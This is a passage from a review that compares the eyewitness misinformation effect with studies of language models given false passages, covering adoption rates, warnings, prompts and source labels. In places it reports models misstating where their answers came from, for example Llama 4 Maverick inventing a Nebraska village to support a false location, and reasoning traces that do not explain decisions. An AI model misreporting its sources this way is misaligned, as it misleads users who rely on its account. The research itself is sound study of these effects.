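The estimate of R doesn't assume independence, but it does assume that people are equally willing to answer under both instructions. Suppose the exclusion instruction makes 10 of the 100 people hold back a screwdriver whose source they don't recollect. Without this caution, the exclusion rate would have been 0.30, giving R = 0.40 and A = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50. The source-monitoring framework gives some reason to expect this problem, since it holds that people demand more evidence when the instructions draw attention to sources.

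R doesn't measure belief either, because the exclusion instruction requires people to leave out the screwdriver whether or not they think the man carried one.

### Milder warnings

Lindsay's instruction that everything relevant in the account is false is an extreme form of warning. In most experiments, researchers warn people only that the account may contain errors or that its author may be incompetent or dishonest. Some go further and reveal the study's real purpose before the test, which psychologists call enlightenment. Warnings given after the misleading account are of particular interest because witnesses have usually talked to someone else before the police interview them.

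In *How to Protect Eyewitness Memory Against the Misinformation Effect*, Blank and Launay (2014) pooled experiments on such late warnings. Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, report that enlightenment is among the most effective kinds of warning. Summarizing the wider literature, they write that warnings reduce or eliminate the effect for single events, but Xie (2026), who also summarizes it in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, concludes that warnings rarely eliminate the effect.

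Besides lost memories, biased answers and confusion about sources, Blank and Launay propose another explanation, that people misunderstand what the memory test is for. An experimenter who presents an account of the slides implies that it is accurate, so participants may treat the test as a request for the best overall version of events and combine everything they have learned. A warning corrects this impression. Participants who stop reporting the screwdriver after a warning may never have confused the account with the slides.

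Warnings also seem to make people examine their memories more carefully. Smołka and Rubínová describe an experiment by Echterhoff and colleagues in which warned participants took longer to answer questions about items from the account and rated their memories of the original items as more vivid, with more visual detail and a clearer sense of place. But Echterhoff's group found that warned participants also rejected some true details because the account had mentioned them, an effect the researchers named the tainted truth effect.

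Smołka and Rubínová tested a warning in a harder situation, where the original event was one of several similar ones. Their 298 participants imagined being an undercover agent and watched videos of four surveillance missions with the same general plot. They then watched another agent report on the first mission. Her report included some false details that appeared in none of the videos and others that came from one of the later missions. Before the test, half the participants read a warning that people's reports can contain mistakes and an instruction to rely only on their own memory of the first mission.

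The participants first wrote down everything they remembered, then answered specific questions, and finally chose between six options for each question. They gave the false details at these rates:

| **Test and type of false detail** | **No warning** | **Warning** |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall, detail from another mission | 4% | 1.5% |
| Free recall, entirely new detail | 2% | 1.5% |
| Specific questions, detail from another mission | 11% | 8% |
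| Specific questions, entirely new detail | 6% | 4.5% |
| Choice of six options, detail from another mission | 17% | 15.5% |
| Choice of six options, entirely new detail | 24.5% | 15.5% |

The warning had a clear effect only on entirely new details, and only when participants chose from a list. The source-monitoring framework predicts the difference between new details and details from another mission. Participants who check whether they have a visual memory of a new detail will usually find none and can reject it. A detail from another mission passes this check because they did see it, so to reject it they have to remember which of four similar videos it came from.

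The warning did not make people more accurate, but the false details had done little harm for it to undo. On the test with six options, unwarned participants chose the right answer 58.5% of the time when the other agent had mentioned a detail only in general terms, 56% to 58% when she had got it wrong, and 74.5% when she had repeated it correctly. Smołka and Rubínová's misinformation effect compares the false details with the other two kinds combined. It therefore came almost entirely from the benefit of hearing the truth twice. The warning was also very general, and its weak result doesn't contradict the stronger results for single events.

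If a warning stops people from giving the suggested answer, this shows that they could answer without the suggestion. It doesn't show that they doubted the suggestion before the warning, because a warning also gives people who sincerely believed it a good reason to abandon it. Whether a claim still influences people's reasoning after they withdraw it is a separate question.

### Knowing the source and believing the detail

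Lindsay, Gonzales and Eso (1995), in *Aware and Unaware Uses of Memories of Postevent Suggestions*, distinguish aware, or knowing, use of a suggestion from unaware use, in which the witness mistakes the suggestion for a memory of the event. They wrote this for a book on child witnesses. A child may repeat an adult's suggestion because contradicting an adult is uncomfortable, or because the child now remembers the event that way. An interviewer might help in the first case by making it easier to disagree, but this would do little for a child who has confused the sources.

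Aware use of a suggestion can reflect real belief rather than mere compliance. *Believing Details Known to Have Been Suggested* (Higham, 1998) shows that people sometimes accept a detail as true of the event even though they know they got it from the later account. This is often reasonable, for instance when a participant never noticed the tool and has no reason to doubt the account.

The usual measures misclassify this participant in opposite ways. A standard memory test counts the answer "screwdriver" as a memory error, although the participant may have no false memory of seeing one. A source test with the options "picture" and "text" records the correct source but not the belief. An opposition test leads the participant to withhold the answer. To detect such a belief, researchers have to ask separately whether people remember seeing the detail, whether they remember reading it, and whether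 they think it is true.

Martínez and colleagues found that people who chose more of the false details from the sentences also agreed more with pseudoscientific claims, such as that flower remedies help with emotional imbalances. They suggest that a tendency to form false memories may contribute to such beliefs. But their main score counts every choice of a false detail, including those that participants correctly traced to the sentences. Someone who readily trusts what they read could score high on both measures without any false memories, so the correlation could reflect either credulity or confusion about sources.

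People can also get the source wrong and still make little use of the detail. Xie reanalysed data from 275 mock jurors who had followed a trial about an alleged sexual assault and then discussed it with two computer-controlled jurors that introduced false details. Xie measured how often participants later attributed these details to the trial, and how much their ratings of the defendant's guilt and the complainant's credibility changed. Details that favoured the prosecution had a clearer effect on memory for the source than on the ratings. This is weak evidence that participants doubted the details, because a rating of guilt depends on the whole case. A juror could be certain that a witness mentioned a minor fact at the trial, and believe the witness, without changing their mind about the verdict.

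## Experiments that set a passage against a model's training

Psychologists could not easily check what a witness remembered before the misleading account. Asking about the tool right after the slides would have made people rehearse their memory of the hammer and so changed it. With a language model, a researcher can ask a question, record the answer, and then ask again in a fresh conversation with a false passage attached. The first question doesn't affect the second answer because the model carries nothing over between conversations.

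### The basic design

The researcher first asks the model a set of questions without any document and keeps the ones it answers correctly. For each of these, the researcher prepares a passage that supports a particular wrong answer. The researcher then gives the model the passage and the question together, and sorts the replies into the trained answer, the planted answer and everything else, including other mistakes and refusals.

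Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) screened their questions strictly in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*. They started with 150 multiple-choice questions on psychology, economics and health, dropped eight that had no believable wrong answer, then kept only the 86 that all five of their models answered correctly at least 80% of the time.

The adoption rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the planted answer. Many papers instead report a memorization ratio, which is the number of trained answers divided by the total number of trained and planted answers. Suppose a model gives the planted answer to 60 of 100 questions, gives the trained answer to 20 and declines to answer the other 20. Its adoption rate is 60% and its memorization ratio is 20 / (20 + 60) = 25%. The ratio excludes refusals, so a model that starts refusing more often can keep the same ratio while giving far fewer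 planted answers.

### Counting only the errors that the passage caused

Some studies skip the screening and give every model every question. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, used 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight, and 920 pairs of web documents that gave opposite answers. To separate the effect of a false document from plain ignorance, they calculated a conditional error rate:

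P(wrong with the false document | right without it) = (number right without it and wrong with it) / (number right without it)

Two invented models show why the condition matters. Each answers 100 questions, and each gets 55 wrong when it has a false document:

| | **Model A** | **Model B** |
|---|---|---|
| Right without a document | 90 | 50 |
| Wrong with the false document | 55 | 55 |
| Of these, right without a document | 45 | 5 |
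| Conditional error rate | 45 / 90 = 50% | 5 / 50 = 10% |

The false documents misled Model A on half of what it knew. Model B was mostly wrong already.

The real data showed a similar pattern. Without a document, a small medical model called BioMed-Llama-3.2-1B was wrong on 66.2% of items and the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 22.1%. With a false document, the rates were 64.8% and 62.2%. The larger model's conditional error rate was 58.7%, compared with 31.9% for Meditron3-8B, a version of it with further medical training.

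The condition does not remove lucky guesses. A model that guessed at random on yes-or-no questions would get half of them right at first, then get half of those wrong the second time. Its conditional error rate would be 50%, even though the document had no effect on its answers. Luo and colleagues reduced this problem by asking each question several times beforehand.

### How the results changed

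Early experiments found models that stuck to their training. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) tested systems that retrieve a passage and then read it to answer a question. They replaced every mention of the correct answer in the passage with a different answer. One altered passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan, rather than Germany, in 1917. When asked whom the US fought in World War I, the model still answered "Germany". One model gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and another, trained on news articles, up to 75%. Larger models gave the original answer more often.

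These researchers selected questions that a model answered correctly with the original passage, rather than questions it could answer unaided. But a model that still answers "Germany" when the passage no longer mentions it must have taken the answer from its training. They regarded this as a fault because the model was supposed to answer from the passage.

How often the models answered from memory instead of from the passage depended partly on how they had been trained. Longpre's group had trained theirs with a single retrieved passage per question. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports memorization ratios below 3.6% and 8.5% on two sets of questions for a model trained with several passages at once. Models relied more on memory when the retrieved passages contained the answer less often, presumably because a model learns to ignore passages that don't help.

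Models also stuck to their training because some passages were crude. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, first swapped single names, which produced a text where London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT kept answering "Washington D.C.", although the researchers had instructed it to use the text. They then had ChatGPT write a coherent passage from scratch for each false answer, and models readily followed these passages.

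Xie's group also kept questions that models had answered wrongly from memory. One model named the wrong producer for the film *The Cardinal*, and the conflicting passage named the right one. In such a case, a model that adopts the passage's claim corrects its own error.

In *ClashEval* (2024), when only the model's own answer was correct, Claude Opus took the wrong answer from the context 31.3% of the time, GPT-4o 60.8% and GPT-3.5 62.6%. When only the context was correct, Claude Opus and GPT-4o both followed it about 90% of the time. The models may be able to tell good passages from bad ones, but differences in how well they remember the answers could also explain this result. A model's memory is likely to be weakest on the questions it gets wrong unaided, so it would follow the context more often on those questions even if it could not judge the passages at all.

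Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, built MisBench, a much larger test with over 10 million generated passages. They selected questions that each model could answer unaided, then gave the model one false passage. On questions about a single fact, every model gave the planted answer more than four times as often as the answer it had learned in training (a memorization ratio below 20%).

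They also asked models directly whether a passage was misinformation. On questions it could answer unaided, GPT-4o labelled 91% of the passages that contradicted a simple fact as misinformation. This doesn't establish that models recognise false claims and repeat them anyway, because all the passages in this test were false, and a model that called everything misinformation would have scored 100%. Results within the Qwen2.5 family suggest that such a bias matters, since the score was 73% at 3 billion parameters, 14% at 7 billion and 69% at 14 billion. GPT-4o still scored 88% on questions it could not answer unaided, so it can't have relied only on knowing the right answer.

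### Small models and the meaning of 4.3%

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer. Each question came with five passages. In one passage, Setiawan replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, for example changing the singer Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. The other four did not contain the correct answer. The models could decline to answer, and Setiawan compared five procedures for deciding when they should.

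The models gave 2,350 answers across all procedures. Of these, 59.6% repeated the planted answer, 36.2% were wrong in some other way and 4.3% were correct.

The 4.3% does not measure how often models resist a false passage that contradicts their knowledge, because they usually had no correct answer to fall back on. Without any passages, they answered only 12% of these questions correctly. The percentages also leave out refusals. Across all 7,980 replies (532 questions, three models and five procedures), the models declined about 70% of the time and repeated the planted answer about 18% of the time. Two of the five procedures lowered adoption by design, because they made the model withhold its answer when a check found that it conflicted with the model's unaided answer.

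### What makes adoption more likely

Models adopt a false claim more readily when the rest of the passage fits it. In Setiawan's experiment, models repeated the planted answer in 66% to 69% of replies to mostly single-fact questions, but only 45% to 50% of replies to questions that require combining several facts. Setiawan suggests that a changed name can break the links between these facts. A false birthplace might contradict the next sentence, whereas replacing Pakistan with Australia as the winner of a cricket final contradicts nothing else in the passage.

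Models also adopt plausible claims more readily. Luo's group compared their own passages with two older collections, and models were least likely to adopt claims from the collection that openly contradicts common sense. The group's psychology passages misled models most. In a second experiment, the group gave models false documents as part of a writing task. The models pointed out the problem in nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. However, the plausibility scores came from the models themselves, so they may partly measure the same readiness to accept a claim that they are supposed to explain.

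Prior knowledge makes a model less likely to accept a passage that contradicts its training. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) reports that models are more likely to keep a trained answer about a famous subject than about an obscure one, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how often the subject appeared in training. Page views measure how famous a subject is, not how well a model knows a particular fact about it, so a model may know who Beethoven was and still be unsure about the detail in question.

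Xie et al. and Peng et al. both found that when a model is given one passage that supports its trained answer and one that contradicts it, the model tends to favour the supporting passage. So even if a model usually adopts the answer in a single contradicting passage, its trained answer may still influence it.

Writing style also has an effect, but it is hard to isolate. Peng's group found that, on single-fact questions, false claims were more persuasive when written like an encyclopedia or scientific reference than when written like a blog. The formal passages also shared more wording with the questions, so the models may have been responding to relevance rather than to an authoritative tone.

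### What models write when they adopt a claim

A model's explanation of its answer might reveal why it adopted the passage's claim. Luo's group asked models to write two to four sentences justifying each multiple-choice answer before giving it. Only about a third of the justifications mentioned that the passage conflicted with what the model knew, and models that mentioned it were much more likely to keep their trained answer.

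Some models, especially Gemini and Qwen, noted the conflict but still chose the passage's answer, which Luo's group call flagged adoption. This resembles a witness knowingly using a suggestion, since the model has noted that it had a different answer. The model may still have chosen the passage's answer either because it found the passage convincing or because it took the task to be about the passage.

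More often, models adopted the claim without comment. Luo's group interpret this as a failure to notice the conflict, but silence is poor evidence of that. Many recent models write a reasoning trace before their reply. Gemini and two models with public weights noted the conflict more often in this trace than in their justifications, while Claude did the reverse. A researcher who reads only one of the two texts will miss some of the conflicts a model noticed.

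Jeripity Venkata tested whether a model's reasoning changes when its answer does. Eight models answered 200 questions, reasoning step by step before each answer. In 71 cases, the same model adopted a false claim under one prompt and rejected it under another. The two pieces of reasoning were almost as similar in meaning (0.784) as when a model gave the same answer twice (0.817). Reasoning about unrelated questions scored 0.140.

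In one such case, the false claim was that Tsutomu Seki is a politician. In both replies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described him as a Japanese astronomer who discovered comets and taught guitar. It then said in one reply that there might be another Tsutomu Seki in politics, and in the other it rejected the claim.

Jeripity Venkata concludes that most of the written reasoning recites what the model knows about the subject rather than explaining its decision. This suggests that the recited facts shouldn't be treated as the model's reasons, but it doesn't show that the models misreport their reasons. Seki's career is the same whichever source the model follows, so most of the text should stay the same. Jeripity Venkata also removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before measuring similarity, and a reason for preferring one source would probably appear in those phrases.

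Confidence was slightly more informative. On obscure subjects, models gave higher confidence ratings when they had known the answer unaided, although this explained only about 2% of the variation. They were also more likely to adopt the false claim when their confidence was low. The rating always came after the written reasoning, so it may only summarise that text. Claude was an exception, often adopting the false claim with high confidence when told to rely on its own knowledge.

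In a few explanations, the models misstated where their answer came from. An automated search flagged between 3.6% and 15.2% of each model's adopted answers as claiming independent knowledge, but about 40% of the flags were mistaken, so the true rates are lower. In one reply, Llama 4 Maverick supported a false location for The Hague by inventing a village of that name in Nebraska. A model's statement that it already knew something is therefore weak evidence that it did.

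### Why adoption does not establish belief

Reporting, obedience and belief all lead a model to give the planted answer, so the adoption rate has the same weakness as the original memory test for misled witnesses. Screening improves on that test by removing most of the questions on which the model had no answer of its own, which correspond to the participants who never noticed the tool. Even after screening, the adoption rate can't show whether a model that defers to the passage does so out of obedience or belief.

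The instructions often make obedience a more likely explanation than belief. Setiawan told models to answer from the passages, as did Xie's group. Zhang and colleagues asked models to answer from their own knowledge when there was no document and from the document when there was one, so the instruction changed together with the evidence. A model that perfectly followed the instruction to use the document would have a conditional error rate of 100%. Jeripity Venkata told models in one condition to answer only from the document, and they adopted the false claim 97.8% of the time and never gave the trained answer. You would expect the same of any competent reader, whether or not it believed the document.

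Comparing true and false documents can at least test whether a model only reports what a document says, since such a model would follow both kinds equally often. In the health experiment, GPT-4o was instructed to use the document, but it followed the correct one on 97.5% of items and the false one on 35.5%. Its training probably influenced its answers, although the correct documents may also have been clearer or better argued. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the correct documents on 70.0% of items and the false ones on 62.2%, which is closer to the pattern expected from a model that only reports but often misreads.

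Even for GPT-4o, this comparison doesn't explain why the model sometimes followed a false document. It may have believed those documents, or it may have followed the instruction unless a claim was too implausible. Researchers have to vary more than the passage to tell these explanations apart. Jeripity Venkata's earlier *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes how the task and the instruction can change which source a model follows.

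## How instructions, wording and named sources change a model's answer

Researchers have also tried to separate obedience from belief by keeping the conflict the same and changing the task, the instruction, the phrasing of the question or the name attached to the claim. Such a change may affect how much the model believes the claim, or only which answer the questioner seems to want. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for hints about the wanted answer, which can lead participants to change their answers without changing their beliefs.

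### The same conflict in different tasks

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze tested six models on the same conflicts in five tasks. They started with claims a model already held, such as that ejected boulders caused the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with its claim, contradicted it plausibly (Mars's gravity caused the grooves) or contradicted it absurdly (aliens made them at a dance party).

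When a passage contradicted what a model had learned in training, the model could still copy the relevant sentence almost as well, but it scored lower on multiple-choice questions that it had to answer from the passage alone. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with what it had learned. A model that only reported what the passage says should do equally well with both. The copying results suggest that the models could find the relevant sentence, so their training probably interfered with their answers.

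The same interference appears when a model grades answers. In one example, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the passage recommended motor oil and honey mixed with vinegar. The reference answer was "yes", and the reply listed the passage's remedies. GPT-4o marked the reply wrong because the advice was dangerous, although the task was only to compare the reply with the reference. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with a human grader less often than human graders agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90, corrected for chance agreement).

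In another task, the model was told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it with an absurd claim, and 33.7% when the contradicting claim was plausible. Instruction-following alone can't explain this, since a model that was only following the instruction would have scored about the same each time. When Sun's group tried stronger and weaker instructions, the overall scores changed, but the differences between the kinds of passage remained.

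GPT-5.2 may have had good reasons to change its answer, though. The plausible contradictions came from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer, and the study counts the model's earlier view as correct even if the passage supports the alternative well. Another model wrote the absurd passages, so the two sets differ in more than plausibility. Each question also had four options, so the scores don't show how often the model's wrong answers matched the passage's claim.

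### Telling the model which source to use

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata sorts experiments into three regimes. In Regime 1, the model sees a document and a question, and the prompt doesn't mention what the model learned in training. In Regime 2, the trained answer and the document compete openly, for example because the model answered the question before seeing the document. In Regime 3, the researcher tells the model which source to use. Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies seemed to contradict each other because they compared results from different regimes.

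Each document in his experiments was a single false sentence, such as a claim that David Nutter directed the film *Supercock*, which Gus Trikonis directed. The models gave the planted answer at these rates:

| **Model** | **Document and question only (Regime 1)** | **Model has already answered (Regime 2)** | **"Use your own knowledge, not the document" (Regime 3)** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 5% |
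| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 63% |

The last column covers 100 questions and the others about 450. Jeripity Venkata gives higher rates for the last column, from 6% to 71%, apparently because he leaves out replies that matched neither the planted nor the trained answer. About half of Gemini's replies matched neither. No model gave its trained answer under the opposite instruction, to answer only from the document, and the same was true in his other study.

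A high adoption rate in Regime 1 therefore doesn't mean that the document has replaced the model's knowledge. Gemini kept following the document even after giving its own answer, but it almost never gave the planted answer when told to use its own knowledge.

The instruction to use the model's own knowledge came with a warning that the document might contain errors. Claude and GPT-5.5 may have dropped the planted answer because they were following the instruction or because the warning made them trust the document less, and the experiment didn't test the two separately.

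Llama and DeepSeek gave planted answers partly because they couldn't answer some of the questions correctly on their own. Under the same instruction, Llama gave the planted answer to 56% of questions about the most obscure subjects and 27% of those about the most famous. Without a document, the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the 450 questions correctly.

GPT-5.5 gave the planted answer to only 5% of questions here, which is surprising because GPT-5.2 lost more than half of its accuracy to a plausible passage under a similar instruction in *Task Matters*. The two tests used different models, but also different evidence. Jeripity Venkata used a bare sentence with a randomly chosen name, while *Task Matters* used full passages on questions where the other answer was defensible. An instruction to ignore a document may work well only when the document is easy to dismiss.

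### Asking the model to check the passage

Telling a model to be careful can make it more likely to repeat a false claim. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked models about news events, first without a passage and then with one that supported a false answer. In the baseline prompt, they told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed correct if the two conflicted. In the "Verify" prompt, they told it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, to treat the passage as the primary basis for its answer, and to decline to answer if the passage failed the check.

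Without a passage, OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered that Joe Biden nominated Xavier Becerra to lead the US health department in December 2020. When given a passage that named Julian Castro instead, it still answered Becerra under the baseline prompt but answered "Castro" under the Verify prompt. Across 1,827 questions about events from before the models' training ended, the Verify prompt raised o4-mini's adoption rate from 33.9% to 87.0%. It raised the rates of the other four models Lai and Huang tested on these questions by 6 to 32 percentage points.

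The Verify prompt combines a check with a rule about which source comes first. To separate them, Lai and Huang wrote a prompt that told models to prefer the passage but didn't ask for a check. They compared the prompts on 902 questions about more recent events:

| **Model** | **Baseline** | **Prefer the passage, no check** | **Verify** |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.1% | 97.0% | 92.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.7% | 96.7% | 79.2% |
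| GPT-4.1-Mini | 95.1% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.6% | 97.0% | 92.8% |
| o4-mini | 82.3% | 97.3% | 95.6% |

All five models adopted more false answers when the prompt gave the passage priority, and fewer when it also asked for a check. So the check probably didn't mislead o4-mini, even though a fluent and consistent passage can pass a check for consistency and may then seem more trustworthy. This is only indirect evidence about the older questions, where o4-mini abandoned answers it could give unaided. The models could answer at most a tenth of the recent questions that way, and the prompts also differ in other wording.

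To find out what o4-mini was doing, Lai and Huang ran a follow-up on 31 recent questions that it had answered correctly both without a passage and under the baseline prompt, but incorrectly under the Verify prompt. One question was when Microsoft ended support for Windows 10. The correct answer is 14 October 2025, but the passage gave 10 October 2028. They asked o4-mini to state what it knew, assess whether the passage agreed, and then answer.

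o4-mini gave the false answer in 27 of the 31 cases, without mentioning its earlier answer or any conflict. Some of the longer replies argued for the false claim. If o4-mini had just been following the instruction despite having the right date, you would expect it to mention that date at least occasionally when asked what it knew. But as with the silent adoptions Luo's group found, the lack of a remark doesn't prove that the model failed to detect the conflict. Lai and Huang had also selected cases in which the model had already given the passage's answer once.

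Models sometimes take an answer from a passage that they judge irrelevant. *MisleadQA* (2026) used passages that were true but did not apply to the question, just as last year's timetable doesn't tell you when this year's train leaves. It also asked each model, in a separate question, whether the passage applied. When the answer was no, five of the six models still gave the passage's misleading answer to between 6.9% and 18.75% of the questions that they could answer unaided. OLMo-2-13B did so 62.3% of the time. This resembles knowingly following a misleading suggestion, but the models judged relevance in a separate question, and that judgement may not have affected their answers.

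### Turning the passage into someone's opinion

The wording of a question can indicate which source a model should use, even without an explicit instruction. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wanted models to stop answering from memory when a passage was more up to date. An early OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, named Jack Dorsey as the head of Twitter even after reading that it was Elon Musk. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the passage as a statement by a man called Bob and added "in Bob's opinion" to the question.

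One experiment gave a model passages containing a false answer to questions that it had answered correctly without a passage. Presenting the passage as Bob's statement and asking for Bob's opinion raised the share of answers taken from the passage from 59.0% to 79.4%, and lowered the share that matched the model's original answer from 32.1% to 9.8%. The memorization ratio, which is the original answers as a share of both kinds combined, fell from 35.2% to 11.0%. Most of this drop didn't depend on Bob, since adding "based on the given text" to the question instead lowered the ratio to 16.6%. In a second task, identifying how two people or organisations in a passage were related, the Bob wording lowered the ratio only from 22.5% to 20.5%.

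If Bob says that Musk runs Twitter, "Musk" is the right answer to a question about Bob's opinion, even if Bob is wrong. So a model that switches its answer to "Musk" when asked that question has shown only that it can attribute a claim to a speaker. To test whether the model trusts Bob, a researcher would have to present the claim as Bob's and then ask who actually runs Twitter.

### Claims from users and documents

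Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 27 models in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*. They put an assertion from a user, a document or both before a commonsense or maths question. The assertions followed templates, so their wording was similar whichever source they named.

They measured each source's influence with odds ratios. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If a correct hint moves a model from being right 50% of the time (odds of 1) to 90% (odds of 9), the hint's odds ratio is 9. On the commonsense questions, a correct assertion from a user multiplied GPT-4o's odds by 7.9, and one from a document by 10.5. Dividing the user figure by the document figure gives 0.75, and a result below 1 means that documents have more influence. The result was below 1 in 39 of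 54 combinations of model and question set.

This ratio covers only correct assertions, but models also favored documents over users when the assertions were wrong. On average, models that had answered correctly kept their answer 41% of the time when a user contradicted them and 31% of the time when a document did. If the models had mainly been seeking the user's approval, users should have influenced them more than documents did. Flattery is therefore unlikely to be the main reason models adopt supplied claims, although it may still contribute when the claim comes from the user.

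The preference for documents is modest and depends on the model and the wording. The ratio ranged from 0.43 to 1.55, where values below 1 mean more reliance on documents than on users. It came close to 1 when the assertion addressed the details of the question instead of just stating an answer. Llama models relied slightly more on users before instruction tuning (an average ratio of 1.19) and more on documents afterwards (0.85). They may have learned that documents are more reliable, or that people who supply a document usually want an answer from it.

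### Governments, newspapers and strangers online

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented both the subjects and the sources so that models would have no trained knowledge of them. The researchers gave a model two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's date of birth, and had it choose between the two values. They then compared its choices with and without source labels. For example, if a model gives one date a probability of 50% without labels, and 70% when that date comes from a government registry and the other from a social media user, its preference for the registry is 20 percentage points.

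All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one without. Governments ranked highest overall, followed by newspapers, with individual people and social media users last. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. These preferences persisted when the models could decline to answer.

A model's answer about a source's credibility doesn't always match how it uses the source. When Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the answers usually agreed with the preferences in the main experiment but clearly contradicted them in 38 of 195 comparisons.

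Repetition could overturn the ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government against the claim of social media users, presented in three ways:

| **How the social media claim appears** | **Average shift in preference** | **Which side models then favoured** |
|---|---|---|
| Two tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |
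| One table that names two users | 6.2 points | Government |

Two independent sources are better evidence than one source repeated, but the models gave a lot of weight to a second copy of the text and little to a second named source. An explicit instruction to consider credibility and disregard repetition weakened this bias in the Qwen models but usually didn't restore the original ranking.

Repetition also affected answers in *Task Matters*. One task gave models two conflicting passages and asked them to discuss both answers. Among the replies that didn't discuss both, the share giving only the answer that contradicted the model's training rose from 23.1% to 48.1% when the passage supporting that answer appeared several times.

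### Asking for the model's own answer

In the opposition test, Lindsay told people that the account was wrong. Two of these experiments gave models similar instructions. Jeripity Venkata told models to use "your own knowledge, not the document", but warned only that the document might contain errors. Lai and Huang gave a stronger warning, that the passage might be deliberately misleading and was probably wrong wherever it contradicted what the model knew.

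Neither prompt states outright that the passage is false. *Social Priors* (2026) uses an approach from Slocum and colleagues in one prompt, which tells a model it has learned something false and asks what it actually believes. But that prompt concerns claims that researchers trained into the model. None of these studies ran an exact counterpart of Lindsay's test for supplied passages, though one may exist.

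Lai and Huang's warning reduced adoption in every model. These are the rates on questions that each model had answered correctly without a passage:

| **Model** | **Baseline** | **Verify** | **Warning** |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2% | 79.6% | 29.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% | 82.3% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 74.1% | 89.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1% | 70.4% | 12.9% |
| o4-mini | 21.9% | 82.3% | 13.8% |

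With the Verify prompt, GPT-5.1 replaced a correct answer with the planted one on 552 questions. With the warning, it answered 546 of those correctly, so it could still access most of the knowledge that the false passage had kept it from using. The warning barely changed accuracy with true passages, whereas Echterhoff's group found that people given a warning sometimes rejected true details too.

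Even with the instruction, the models sometimes adopted the passage's claim, GPT-4.1-Mini most often. In Lindsay's experiment, people who still reported a suggested detail had probably forgotten where it came from. Forgetting is harder to infer in a model, because the passage is still in its context. The model may have ignored the instruction, or accepted the passage so fully that it treated the claim as its own knowledge. Some of its correct answers without the passage may also have been lucky guesses, since Lai and Huang asked each question only once.

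A smaller test suggests that models don't follow such instructions literally. Li and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only from its own knowledge. In its reasoning mode, it kept a correct answer against a wrong assertion 56.5% of the time, up from 45.3% without the instruction. But it accepted correct assertions as readily as before, which it would not have done if it were ignoring all outside claims. Perhaps the instruction made it check assertions more carefully instead of excluding them.

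### Source-tracking or demand

GPT-5.5 can give the planted answer when asked about the document and leave it out when asked about its own knowledge. It could hardly do this without tracking which answer came from the document. The switch to Bob's opinion requires a similar distinction. These results are the best signs of source-tracking in the experiments, but they also show that the model's answer depends on what the prompt asks for. They don't establish which answer the model believes, or whether it believes either.

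The instruction to prefer the passage is the clearest case of demand. It gave models no new information about whether the passage was true, yet every model adopted more false answers. The same instruction probably explains much of o4-mini's results under the Verify prompt. But demand is a poor explanation for GPT-5.2's behaviour when Sun's group told it to ignore the passage, because the model gave up its own answer far more often for a plausible claim than for an absurd one.

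Labels such as "government" and "document" fit either explanation, because they give the model a reason to trust a claim and also hint at which answer a questioner would consider correct. The models gave a claim more weight when the same social media user said it twice, which suggests that any source-tracking behind these preferences is shallow.

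## Tests of whether models can say where information came from

In the experiments on instructions and labels, researchers infer source-tracking from changes in a model's answer. They can also ask a model directly where a piece of information came from, as Lindsay and Johnson asked people. But those participants had to rely on memory, because they could no longer see the picture or the description, whereas a model's context usually still contains the document. If a user asks where "450 °F" came from, the model can find the figure in the document, so a correct answer may show only that the model can search its context.

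A model can look back through its context to check that a document contains a figure, but this doesn't show that its answer came from the document, because it may have learned the figure in training. In a long conversation, the context also includes the model's own earlier replies alongside the user's messages. A model that confuses the two could invent a figure in one reply and later attribute it to the user.

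### Supplied words and the model's own words

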